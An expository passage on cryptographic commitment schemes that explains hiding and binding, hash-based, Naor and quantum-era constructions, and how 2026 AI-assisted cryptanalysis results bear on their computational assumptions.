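Alice must also check Bob's h, because her commitment is perfectly hiding only if h is a member of the group other than 1. If h is 1, then hʳ is always 1 and her commitment is just gᵐ. Bob could try a subtler trick and send h = 15, which is not in the group. Alice's commitment to 3 with r = 5 is then 11, which is not in the group either. Bob knows that this happens only when r is odd, so he can narrow m down to 0, 3, 6, 8 or 9. Alice can catch both tricks by checking that h is not 1 and that h¹¹ is 1.

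A system with many users needs an h whose discrete logarithm nobody knows. One way to get one is to hash a public phrase and convert the result into a member of the group. Suppose the hash leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 8, so h = 8. This is a member of the group, and nobody used an exponent of g to find it. Calculating g¹⁰ instead would also give a member of the group, h = 6, but it would be a mistake because anyone who can hash the phrase would know that a is 10. Cryptographers call public values whose origin can be checked in this way "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. The method also works for ElGamal, where it produces a public key whose secret key nobody knows.

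Alternatively, the users can make h together. *Private, Auditable, and Distributed Ledger for Financial Institutes* (2025) suggests that every party contribute a random member of the group and that they combine the contributions, so that no single party determines h. But whoever contributes last can choose h if the others have already revealed their numbers. Suppose the first party contributes 3 and the second wants h to be 8, whose discrete logarithm it knows. The second party contributes 18, because 3 × 18 = 54, which is 8 modulo 23.

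Pedersen proposed using either a trusted centre or a coin-flipping protocol to choose the public values. A coin-flipping protocol like Blum's stops the last party from adjusting its number, but it needs another commitment scheme, because the parties do not yet have an h.

None of these methods stops an unbounded Alice from computing a from g and h. A quantum computer could also compute a, which would break binding for every commitment that uses that h. Babbush and colleagues call this an "on-setup" attack. The attacker computes a once, and anyone who obtains it can then equivocate on an ordinary computer.

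## On which side do hash-based commitments fall?

Pedersen and ElGamal commitments need public values that nobody has tampered with, and each loses one of its two properties if someone can compute discrete logarithms. Many systems instead commit with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Alice draws a random number r, hashes it together with her value m and sends Bob the result. She opens the commitment by revealing m and r, and Bob checks that they hash to the same result.

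Hash-based commitments are not perfectly binding, though people often describe them that way because nobody has ever found a collision in SHA-256. Collisions must exist, because a one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, so there are 2 to the power 8 million such files and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. On average, an astronomical number of files share each hash. An unbounded Alice who has committed to one file can search for another with the same hash and open the commitment to that file instead.

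The binding is therefore computational. It lasts as long as the hash function is collision resistant, meaning that finding two inputs with the same hash takes too much computation. Alice can use any two inputs that match, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs she has tried, so she needs about 2¹²⁸ hashes, not 2²⁵⁶. That is far more than anyone can compute, but older hash functions have failed. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Collisions in SHA-1 had existed since its publication in 1995, and only the difficulty of finding one had protected the people who relied on it.

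### The minimum length of a binding commitment

No commitment shorter than the value can be perfectly binding. Suppose Alice commits to a k-bit value by sending a single L-bit message. For each of the 2ᵏ possible values, pick one message that an honest Alice might send. If two values shared a message, she could open it to either, so perfect binding requires all 2ᵏ messages to be different. There are only 2ᴸ L-bit messages, so L must be at least k.

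Hiding makes the commitment longer. If each value had only a few possible commitments, Bob could guess a value, commit to it himself and see whether the result matched Alice's commitment. If he guesses correctly and the value has N possible commitments, he gets a match with probability at least 1/N. Keeping this probability below 2⁻¹²⁸ requires at least 2¹²⁸ commitments for every value. Perfect binding means no two values can share a commitment, so the commitment must be at least k + 128 bits long.

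Statistical binding barely relaxes the bound. It allows double openings for a small fraction of the messages or public values that Bob might supply, but for almost all of them there must be none, so the same counting argument applies.

A 32-byte commitment to a long document, a database or the weights of an AI model can therefore be only computationally binding. Bitansky, Haitner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* that commitments shorter than the committed value are known to follow from collision resistance, but are not known to follow from the weaker property the paper studies, distributional collision resistance.

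### The length of the random number

The length bound does not settle the question for short values. A 256-bit hash is long enough to be perfectly binding when Alice commits to a single bit, but whether it is depends largely on how many random numbers she can choose from.

This is easy to calculate in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a huge table of random entries that anyone can look up. Suppose each entry has 256 bits and Alice commits to heads or tails. The table below gives the chance that an unbounded Bob guesses her choice correctly, and the chance that an unbounded Alice can find a commitment that opens both ways.

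| Length of r | Bob guesses the call | Alice finds a double opening |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | Almost always | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| 128 bits | Almost always | 63% |
| 256 bits | 76% | Almost always |
| 512 bits | 50% | Almost always |

With a 128-bit r, there are 2¹²⁸ inputs for heads and 2¹²⁸ for tails, which makes 2²⁵⁶ heads-tails pairs. Each pair collides with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the table contains one collision on average, and at least one with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With a 512-bit r, each hash has about 2²⁵⁶ inputs for heads and almost exactly as many for tails, so Bob's advantage over guessing is less than 2⁻¹²⁸.

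The same formula is thus statistically binding with a short r and statistically hiding with a long one. A 256-bit r, a natural choice for a 256-bit hash, gives neither property. A typical hash then has about one input for each call, but the numbers vary, so Bob can guess the call with more inputs. Each party therefore depends on the other's computing power being limited. A 64-bit r is not a practical choice, because Bob has to try at most 2⁶⁵ inputs, which a large computing operation can manage.

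To get statistical binding and keep r long enough to resist a search, Alice needs a longer hash. A common choice is a k-bit value, a k-bit random number and a 3k-bit output. If Alice has made an honest commitment and later wants to change it, there are about 2²ᵏ other inputs, each of which matches her commitment with probability 2⁻³ᵏ. The chance that a second opening exists is therefore about 2⁻ᵏ, or 2⁻¹²⁸ for k = 128.

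But this calculation assumes that Alice committed honestly, which the binding game does not require. An unbounded Alice can search the whole table before she commits. The 2²ᵏ inputs form about 2⁴ᵏ⁻¹ pairs. With a 3k-bit output, about 2ᵏ⁻¹ of these pairs collide, and she can commit to an input from one of them. The 3k-bit output therefore stops her only if she decides to cheat after committing. A 5k-bit output stops her in either case, because the expected number of collisions falls to 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

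These figures are exact only for a random table. SHA-256 is one fixed function, and nobody has proved how evenly its collisions are spread.

### A hash without a random number

*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, tweeted a hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper on quantum attacks against lattice cryptography. He wanted to be able to prove later that he had known the title. Michael DeBono soon recovered the title with two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be".

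DeBono could confirm a guess at the title only by hashing it and getting the same result. This works if Hoskinson hashed the title alone or with something easy to guess, but not if he included a secret random number.

DeBono did not need a weakness in the hash function. A hash without a random number protects a value only if the list of plausible values is too long to search. The title's sixteen words would have been impossible to guess if they had been drawn at random from a dictionary, but paper titles follow conventions, and rumours about the subject were already circulating.

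Language models are well suited to this kind of guessing because they assign probabilities to text. Suppose a model gave the true title a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2⁴⁰ titles can be that likely, and the true one is among the first 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, on a list sorted by probability. Checking them all at a billion hashes a second takes 18 minutes, although producing the list would take much longer. Better models shorten the list, so a value that was safe to hash on its own a few years ago may not be safe now.

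Hashing the title with a 128-bit random number would have prevented this. DeBono would have had to try up to 2¹²⁸ random numbers for each title, and Hoskinson would only have had to publish the number along with the title.

The guess broke hiding but not binding. Hoskinson could still show that he had posted the hash before the paper came out, but the hash could not prove how he had learned the title. Aaronson's post originally described him as one of the cryptographers briefed on the result, but the later version that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* calls him only a cryptocurrency executive.

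### Naor's scheme: binding by counting

Moni Naor's scheme achieves statistical binding without the assumption that a hash function behaves like a random table. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Alice could build G from a good hash function by hashing the seed together with 1, then 2, then 3, and joining the results.

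To let Alice commit to one bit, the two of them exchange two messages:

1. Bob sends a random string R of 3n bits.
2. Alice draws an n-bit seed s. To commit to 0, she sends G(s), which also has 3n bits. To commit to 1, she sends G(s) ⊕ R. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.

She opens the commitment by revealing the bit and s.

This toy version uses n = 2, so there are four seeds and each string has six bits. The last two columns show what Alice would send to commit to 1 for two different choices of R.

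| Seed | Commit to 0 | Commit to 1, if R = 111111 | Commit to 1, if R = 011101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 010011 | 101100 | 001110 |
| 01 | 110100 | 001011 | 101001 |
| 10 | 001110 | 110001 | 010011 |
| 11 | 101011 | 010100 | 110110 |

If Bob sends 111111, the eight possible commitments are all different, so Alice cannot cheat, however much computing power she has. If he sends 011101, she can reply with 010011 and later open it to 0 with seed 00 or to 1 with seed 10.

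For Alice to cheat, there must be two seeds s and s′ with G(s) = G(s′) ⊕ R, which is the same as G(s) ⊕ G(s′) = R. There are 2ⁿ choices for each seed, so at most 2²ⁿ strings R allow cheating. Bob picks from 2³ⁿ strings, so the chance that he picks a bad one is at most

2²ⁿ / 2³ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ

In the toy version this limit is 1/4. The true figure is 7/64, because swapping s and s′ gives the same R, and the four pairs with equal seeds all give 000000. With n = 128, Bob sends 384 bits, and the chance that even an unbounded Alice can cheat is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

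The counting argument works because Alice cannot influence R. If she chose it, she could pick two seeds and announce R = G(s) ⊕ G(s′). The 3k-bit hash failed against an Alice who planned ahead because Bob contributed nothing to it.

Alice doesn't need to check Bob's string, because her bit stays hidden from an efficient Bob whatever he sends. If she used a truly random string instead of G(s), combining it with R would give another random string, and Bob could not tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1. So if he can tell them apart in the real scheme, he can also tell G's output from random, which an efficient Bob cannot do. If he sent a string of zeros, commitments to 0 and 1 would be identical, and he would only lose his own protection against Alice changing her bit. An unbounded Bob, however, can try every seed and read the bit.

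One R works for any number of commitments, as long as Alice draws a new seed each time. If R is good, no double opening exists for any of them. Pedersen's h is different, because its discrete logarithm always exists and Alice might eventually find it.

### Statistical hiding from a hash function

In the 512-bit row of the table above, hiding is statistical only if the hash function behaves like a random table. A poorly designed function might copy the value into its output. Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann, and separately Halevi and Micali, showed how to get statistical hiding from any function that shortens its input enough. Alice hashes a random string and masks her value with what the hash leaves undetermined about that string.

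Bitansky and colleagues give the version for a single bit b. Alice draws a long random string x and sends

h(x), s, b ⊕ e

where s is a random string and e is a bit computed from x and s by a procedure called an extractor. A simple extractor uses s to select some of the bits of x, and sets e to 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Alice opens the commitment by revealing x.

Suppose x has four bits and h(x) has two. The first bit of h(x) is 1 if the first two bits of x differ, and the second is 1 if the last two differ. If Alice draws x = 1011, she gets h(x) = 10. Bob knows that x is 1000, 1011, 0100 or 0111. If s is 0110, it selects the middle two bits, and e is 0, 1, 1 or 0 for these four strings. The two values of e are equally likely, so Bob learns nothing about b from b ⊕ e.

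If s is 1100 instead, it selects the first two bits. Bob knows that they differ, so he knows that e is 1 and can read b. In this small example, 4 of the 16 possible strings s reveal b, so the scheme is statistically hiding, not perfectly hiding. With a 512-bit x and a 256-bit hash, Bob's chance of guessing b exceeds one half by less than 2⁻¹²⁸. The proof relies only on the limit to how much information 256 bits can carry, so it holds even if h is a very poor hash function.

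Binding depends on how hard it is to find collisions in h. The commitment fixes s and the masked bit, so opening it to both 0 and 1 requires two different values of e. These must come from two different strings x and x′ with the same hash, so Alice can open the commitment both ways only if she has found a collision.

To commit to a long file, Alice can first hash the file, then use this method to commit to each bit of the hash. Her commitment is still statistically hiding, and its size doesn't depend on the file's length.

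In the formal version, Bob picks h at random from a large family of functions and sends it to Alice. For any single function with collisions, there is a short program that prints one, even if nobody knows how to write it, so collision resistance cannot be defined for one fixed function. Choosing h at random solves this problem. Because Bob makes the choice, it also prevents Alice from designing h around a collision she already knows.

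### How many messages does each side cost?

One-way functions are enough for both kinds of commitment, but the constructions differ greatly in efficiency. Haitner et al.'s *Inaccessible Entropy I* describes statistically binding commitments as "well understood for a long time". Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, and Naor's scheme uses that generator to commit in only two messages.

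Statistical hiding takes many more rounds to achieve from the same starting point, a one-way function. The construction in *Inaccessible Entropy I* needs on the order of (n/log n)² rounds, where n is the length of the function's input. This improved on an earlier method that needed a large, unspecified polynomial number of rounds. If the protocol may use a short hint that depends only on n, the number falls to about n/log n. For n = 256, ignoring constant factors, that is a drop from about 1,000 rounds to 32.

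Stronger assumptions make both kinds of commitment more efficient. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that rearranges its inputs, so no two inputs share an output.

| Starting point | Statistical binding | Statistical hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Any one-way function | 2 messages | About (n/log n)² rounds |
| One-way permutation | 1 message | About n/log n rounds |
| Collision-resistant hash family | 2 messages | 2 messages |

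Haitner and colleagues proved in *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* that every construction in a broad class, called "fully black-box", needs on the order of n/log n rounds and requires Alice to send on the order of n bits. These constructions use the permutation only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, and their security proofs must treat a successful attacker the same way. The bounds hold even if Bob follows the rules, and even for trapdoor permutations, which anyone with the secret key can easily reverse.

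Their proof extends Simon's imaginary collision finder to conversations. The new device, Sam, takes a partial conversation and returns another private state that Alice might have been in. An attacker who makes d + 1 nested calls to Sam can break the binding of any statistically hiding scheme with d rounds. But if the nesting is shallow, Sam is almost no help in reversing a random permutation. In a scheme with too few rounds, Alice could therefore use Sam to open her commitment to two different values while the permutation stayed hard to reverse. This means no black-box proof could derive the scheme's binding from the hardness of reversing the permutation.

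The lower bounds do not apply to the two-message scheme from collision-resistant hashing, which starts from a different assumption. They also weaken if the permutation is harder to reverse. If reversing it takes time s(n), the round bound becomes n/log s(n), which is constant when s(n) grows exponentially. Running the protocol with a smaller permutation also lowers the bound, to a smaller power of n, but makes the protocol less secure. The communication bound covers only the bits Alice sends, while in the best known scheme Bob sends about n² bits.

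Bitansky and colleagues prove that distributional collision resistance, a weaker property than full collision resistance, is enough for statistically hiding commitments with a constant number of rounds. Under this property, an attacker may be able to find collisions, but cannot produce ones in which the first input is uniformly random and the second is equally likely to be any input with the same hash.

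They also prove a partial converse. In any two-message statistically hiding scheme, we can treat Bob's message as describing a hash function that maps Alice's bit and random number to her reply. Statistical hiding means the reply reveals almost nothing about the bit, so the two inputs in a random collision contain different bits about half the time. Anyone who could produce random collisions could therefore equivocate. Since the scheme is binding, it must contain a hash function whose random collisions are hard to find, even if it was designed without one.

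### A committer with a quantum computer

Collision resistance is enough to bind a committer with an ordinary computer, but it may not be enough to bind one with a quantum computer, even if the quantum computer cannot find collisions.

Suppose Alice can make a commitment, wait for Bob's coin flip and then open it to whichever call wins. If her computer is an ordinary one, she could save a copy of its memory just after committing, then run it once as if Bob had announced heads and once as if he had announced tails. This would give her two different openings of the same commitment, and so a collision. If collisions are infeasible to find, she cannot have this ability.

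The argument fails for a quantum computer because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Alice can hash a superposition of all possible inputs and measure only the output. This gives her an ordinary hash to send to Bob, while her memory holds a superposition of all the inputs that produce it. If she measured her memory, she would get a random opening, which wouldn't help her cheat. But if she could steer the superposition towards the call she wants before measuring, she could open to that call. The measurement would destroy the superposition, so she would get only one opening and would never hold a collision.

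In 2014 Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh showed that this can happen in principle. They described a hash function, together with idealised operations that everyone can use, for which a quantum computer cannot find collisions but can open a commitment to any requested value. The example is artificial, and nobody has shown that SHA-256 or any other standard hash function allows such an attack. But the example shows that no general proof can derive binding against a quantum Alice from collision resistance alone.

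In 2016, Dominique Unruh proposed a stronger requirement called collapse-binding. Alice sends a commitment and hands over a superposition of valid openings. Someone then either measures the committed value or leaves it alone, and returns the superposition to her. The scheme is collapse-binding if no efficient quantum computer can tell which happened noticeably better than by guessing. Alice's superposition is then no more useful to her than a single fixed value.

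A hash function has the corresponding property, called "collapsing", if nobody can detect a measurement of its whole input. We can show in three steps that a collapsing function stops the attack.

1. Suppose Alice can open to whichever call Bob names. Before he names one, someone measures the input in her memory and writes it down. This is an opening to one of the two calls.
2. Her method must still work almost as well as before, because otherwise its failure would reveal the measurement.
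3. Bob now names the other call, and she opens to it. Together with the opening written down earlier, this makes a collision.

But a collapsing function is also collision-resistant, because anyone who knew a collision could put its two inputs into an equal superposition and later test whether the superposition was still intact. This test would detect a measurement half the time. Step 3 is therefore impossible, so the attack fails.

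Unruh proved that a random table is collapsing, which is the main reason to expect that well-designed hash functions are too. Unruh also showed that the Halevi–Micali construction is collapse-binding if its hash function is collapsing, so a commitment can be both statistically hiding and binding against a quantum Alice.

Statistically binding schemes need no extra assumption here. In Naor's scheme with a good R, all valid openings of a given commitment contain the same bit. Even if Alice holds a superposition of openings, measuring the bit leaves the superposition unchanged because only one result is possible.

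## How close is a real AI to the unbounded adversary?

No AI has unlimited computing time, but an AI may not need it to break a commitment. Someone who calls an AI "unbounded" might mean that it can do more computation, invent better algorithms, or steal secrets through faulty software. More computation alone brings an AI hardly any closer to the unbounded adversary. A good enough algorithm makes an AI just as dangerous as that adversary to the schemes the algorithm applies to. The unbounded adversary cannot steal secrets through faulty software, because it sees only the messages it receives.

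### More computation

If Alice hashes her value with a 256-bit random number r, and Bob can test a guess at r only by hashing it, he has 2²⁵⁶ numbers to try. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a key search of this size in which each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core, 3 GHz processor and every core tests one key per clock cycle. Together they would test about 3 × 10²¹ keys a second, and the average search would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. If every processor were a trillion times faster, the search would still take about 6 × 10³⁵ years.

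Bob's intelligence does not affect this calculation, because Alice drew r at random and he has no reason to try one number before another.

### Better algorithms

A better algorithm reduces the number of steps. Suppose Alice wants the discrete logarithm of h = 8 in the group of eleven numbers formed by the powers of 4 modulo 23. Instead of trying the exponents one by one, she could use Daniel Shanks's method and write down only the first four powers, 1, 4, 16 and 18. The next power, 4⁴, is 3. She divides 8 by 3 and gets 18, because 3 × 18 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 modulo 23. In her list, 18 is 4³, so 8 is 4⁴ × 4³, or 4⁷.

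The saving is small here, but it grows with the size of the group. In a group with 2²⁵⁶ members, Alice needs a list of about 2¹²⁸ powers and about 2¹²⁸ divisions. The table shows how long Wang and colleagues' imaginary machine would need if each step took one clock cycle.

| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every 256-bit random number | 2²⁵⁶ | 10⁴⁸ years |
| Find a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve, Shanks's method | 2¹²⁸ | 3.5 billion years |
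| The same, with a method rumoured in December 2026 | 2⁸⁵ | 3.5 hours |

The last row comes from *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), which reports speculation that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Breaking x bits of security takes about 2ˣ steps. Cook estimates that breaking 85 bits would cost around $100 million, though his rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion. That would pay for one discrete logarithm, which is enough to break the binding of every Pedersen commitment, or the hiding of every ElGamal commitment, that shares the same h.

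Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any method that only multiplies and compares group members needs about 2¹²⁸ steps in a group of this size. A faster method would have to use some particular property of the curve, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

### Secrets from faulty software

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company's researchers tried. The programs included several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had made mistakes in the code but the mathematics was sound.

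If Bob can read r from Alice's computer, he can work out her value, even if her commitment is perfectly hiding. Sometimes he can guess r without breaking in. Between 2006 and 2008, a bug in Debian's version of the OpenSSL library limited its random number generator to 32,768 possible starting points on a given type of machine. If Alice had used it to draw r for a Pedersen commitment C, Bob could have calculated C/hʳ for each possible r and looked for one that gave a plausible value.

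Alice can attack binding in the same way. If Bob chose h for her Pedersen commitment and kept its discrete logarithm on his computer, she can steal the logarithm and open the commitment to any value. Under perfect binding, Bob has no such secret, though Alice could still try to replace the commitment in his records. Bob can guard against this by publishing the commitment, but Alice can't protect r that way because it has to stay secret.

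### HAWK and AES, July 2026

Anthropic's July results showed that an AI can also find flaws in the mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards body NIST was considering it, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a symmetry in HAWK's lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) that nobody had exploited before. This cut the number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security.

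The attack concerns the assumption that it is hard to find the transformation that turns one lattice into another. Pedersen, ElGamal and hash-based commitments do not rely on that assumption, and Anthropic found that the attack does not extend to other lattice schemes.

The second result concerned AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Mythos made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attacker also needs to see the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of its own choice. Alice could use AES as the pseudorandom generator in Naor's scheme, with her 128-bit seed as the key. Bob would then see only three blocks of output for each seed, so the attack would not help him even if Alice had used the 7-round version. Alice's inability to change her bit does not depend on AES.

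The same researchers found smaller improvements, of less than a factor of ten, in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. These results are more directly relevant to hash-based commitments. A factor of ten removes about 3 bits of security, which hardly matters for SHA-1 because it was already unsafe. The researchers reported no similar improvement against SHA-256.

### Structured lattices, November 2026

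On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes schemes more efficient. Two of NIST's new standards use module lattices: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers formed that month, examined the work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

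The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n to the power log n, where n measures the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an algorithm that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But the constants are enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, which makes the attack much slower than guessing a 256-bit key. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while the standards fix it at 256, 512 or 1,024.

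Some commitments rest on these problems. Structured lattices are a natural choice for replacing Pedersen or ElGamal with a quantum-safe commitment, and at least one of that commitment's hiding and binding properties has to be computational. Its designer now has a reason to prefer unstructured lattices, because Anthropic found no better attack on them and produced some new evidence that they are secure. The result does not apply to discrete logarithms or hash functions.

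CIRG also mentions that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a certain kind of logic puzzle with N yes-or-no variables takes time exponential in N. A refutation does not necessarily threaten hash-based commitments, even though finding a collision in SHA-256 can be written as such a puzzle, because the puzzle would have tens of thousands of variables. With 25,000 variables, even a method that took only 2^(N/100) steps would need 2²⁵⁰ steps, while an ordinary collision search needs 2¹²⁸.

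### The undisclosed weaknesses, December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA was referring to weaknesses they had found. They wrote that the flaws "have always existed", are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither they nor the NSA named the algorithms.

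Outsiders have tried to work out which ones they are. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, a group that includes the widely used P-256, but still accepted P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. However, Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list could look the same without any new attack.

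The list is weak evidence by itself, but there is other evidence. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the elliptic curve P-256 was "broken", which to cryptographers can mean merely that it is weaker than they believed. Elliptic curves therefore look like the best guess.

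If the guess is right, the effect on commitments depends on what the attack needs. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) lists some possibilities:

- It needs many signatures from one device. Pedersen and ElGamal commitments involve no signatures, so they would probably be safe.
- It needs a huge table that somebody calculates once. Everyone who uses the same curve would then be at risk, whatever h they chose.
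- It needs only the public key. Since h has the same form as a public key, the attack would apply directly to Pedersen's binding and ElGamal's hiding.

Pedersen's hiding and ElGamal's binding would still hold in all three cases. Hash functions are probably unaffected too, because the companies said that their findings leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. This is only indirect evidence that hash-based commitments are safe, because their binding depends on collision resistance, which the designers of SLH-DSA deliberately avoided relying on.

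### Can intelligence defeat a hardness assumption?

Wang and colleagues argue that cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, as long as the assumptions are true and nobody leaks the keys. They are right, because the definition of computational security allows the adversary in the binding game to be any efficient program, including any AI that runs on a real computer.

They then conclude that an AI with infinite intelligence would have no attack left except exhaustive search. This doesn't follow, even for their own examples of factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves. Shanks's method is already faster than exhaustive search on every elliptic curve. The assumption is only that no method is too much faster, and a more intelligent adversary might find one that is.

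AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that AI could overturn such assumptions. An attack either recovers the key or fails, so AI companies can train models by trial and error, starting with weakened ciphers and moving to harder ones. Human scrutiny has also been limited. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's standards.

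Some attacks are easier to check than others. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a small key. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, which nobody can run, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

The AI Frontiers article uses complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's classification of five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. In "Cryptomania", strangers can agree on a secret key over a public line. In "Minicrypt", they can't, but one-way functions still exist. ElGamal's hiding would fail in Minicrypt, because the assumption behind it would also let strangers agree on a key, and Pedersen's binding would be in serious doubt. But even if the article is right, commitments in general would survive, since one-way functions are enough to build both statistically binding and statistically hiding schemes.

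AI Frontiers considers one-way functions much safer than public-key encryption because there are countless ways to scramble an input thoroughly but few structures that allow public keys. The 2026 results fit this view so far. The serious advances were against highly structured problems, and full AES remains unbroken. But Impagliazzo's other three worlds have no one-way functions, and so no commitment that protects both parties.

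In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that the field gets stronger through attacks. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In her view, confidence in a system should come from how well it withstands scrutiny. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, but she opposes slowing the research because adversaries could make the same discoveries.

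HAWK supports her case, since the flaw was found before anyone had deployed the scheme. But a record of surviving attacks is evidence only against attackers as strong as those who tried, and HAWK's two years of review gave little assurance once a stronger one arrived. The record also has to be public. In the case of the December weaknesses, people choosing a commitment scheme today know that something has failed but not what.

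Another response is to look for problems that no algorithm can solve, as Zhang (2026) suggests in *What AI Cannot Solve*, which proposes this as a research programme. One candidate is Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

But Alice needs a particular equation that she knows a solution to. Suppose she picks secret whole numbers and publishes an equation that they solve. Bob knows that a solution exists, so he can try all the whole numbers in order and is certain to find one eventually. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will take him long. Zhang recognises that a problem having no general solution doesn't make any particular case of it hard. The paper's example hides a bit behind a finite system of quadratic equations, and its security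 depends on an ordinary hardness assumption. Uncomputability therefore offers no protection against an unbounded adversary, who can finish any finite search, and so far it offers no more protection against a real one than an ordinary hardness assumption does.

### What the unbounded model is for

Anyone who relies on a computational property has to forecast how many steps the best attack will take, how soon somebody will find it, and whether that person will tell them. The estimate for HAWK-256 was wrong by a factor of 67 million. If the rumour about elliptic curves is true, the estimate for P-256 was wrong by a factor of about 9 trillion, after much of the internet had relied on it for decades.

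The unbounded adversary is a worst case that covers every algorithm anyone could discover. A designer who uses it therefore doesn't have to forecast what AI will be able to do, or believe that an unbounded machine will ever exist. The model does not cover theft, so Alice still has to keep r safe.

An unconditional property would still hold if someone proved that P equals NP. If the proof came with a practical algorithm, an AI could find collisions in SHA-256, compute discrete logarithms and recover the seeds in Naor's scheme. But it still could not tell which of the eleven openings of the Pedersen commitment 12 Alice had used, or find a second opening in Naor's scheme if Bob's random string was good. A proof that P does not equal NP would not be enough to guarantee the computational properties, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, and those may not be the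 cases that Alice and Bob use.

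## What is lost when the computational half fails, and when?

Every commitment scheme that Alice and Bob can build on their own has at least one computational property, which somebody may eventually break. The damage depends partly on when that happens. Suppose they flip their coin on Monday with a Pedersen commitment, and on Tuesday Alice learns the discrete logarithm of h. She can now open Monday's commitment to either call, but Bob has already accepted her opening and they have settled who gets the car. If she had used ElGamal, Bob could break the hiding on Tuesday, but he would learn only the call she had already revealed.

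Binding only has to hold until the receiver accepts the opening, but hiding has to hold for as long as the secret matters, because anyone who kept a copy of the commitment can attack it decades later. In a coin flip, both periods end at almost the same time because the opening reveals the secret. In a sealed-bid auction, they can end years apart because the losing bidders may never open their bids and may want to keep them private long after the sale.

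### Everlasting security

A protocol has everlasting security if its hardness assumptions need to hold only while it runs. An adversary who gets unlimited computing power afterwards learns nothing more from the messages it saved. In *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, Moran and Naor (2006) borrowed the word "everlasting" from Aumann and colleagues and applied it to elections. They argued that a hardness assumption protecting the count has to hold only during the election, while one protecting the voters' privacy has to hold forever.

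*Security Models For Everlasting Privacy* (Grontas, Pagourtzis and Zacharakis, 2020) describes two adversaries, one present and one future. The present adversary has limited computing power but can corrupt voters and store the messages it sees. The future adversary has powerful computers, the old public data, and perhaps some private data that an insider kept.

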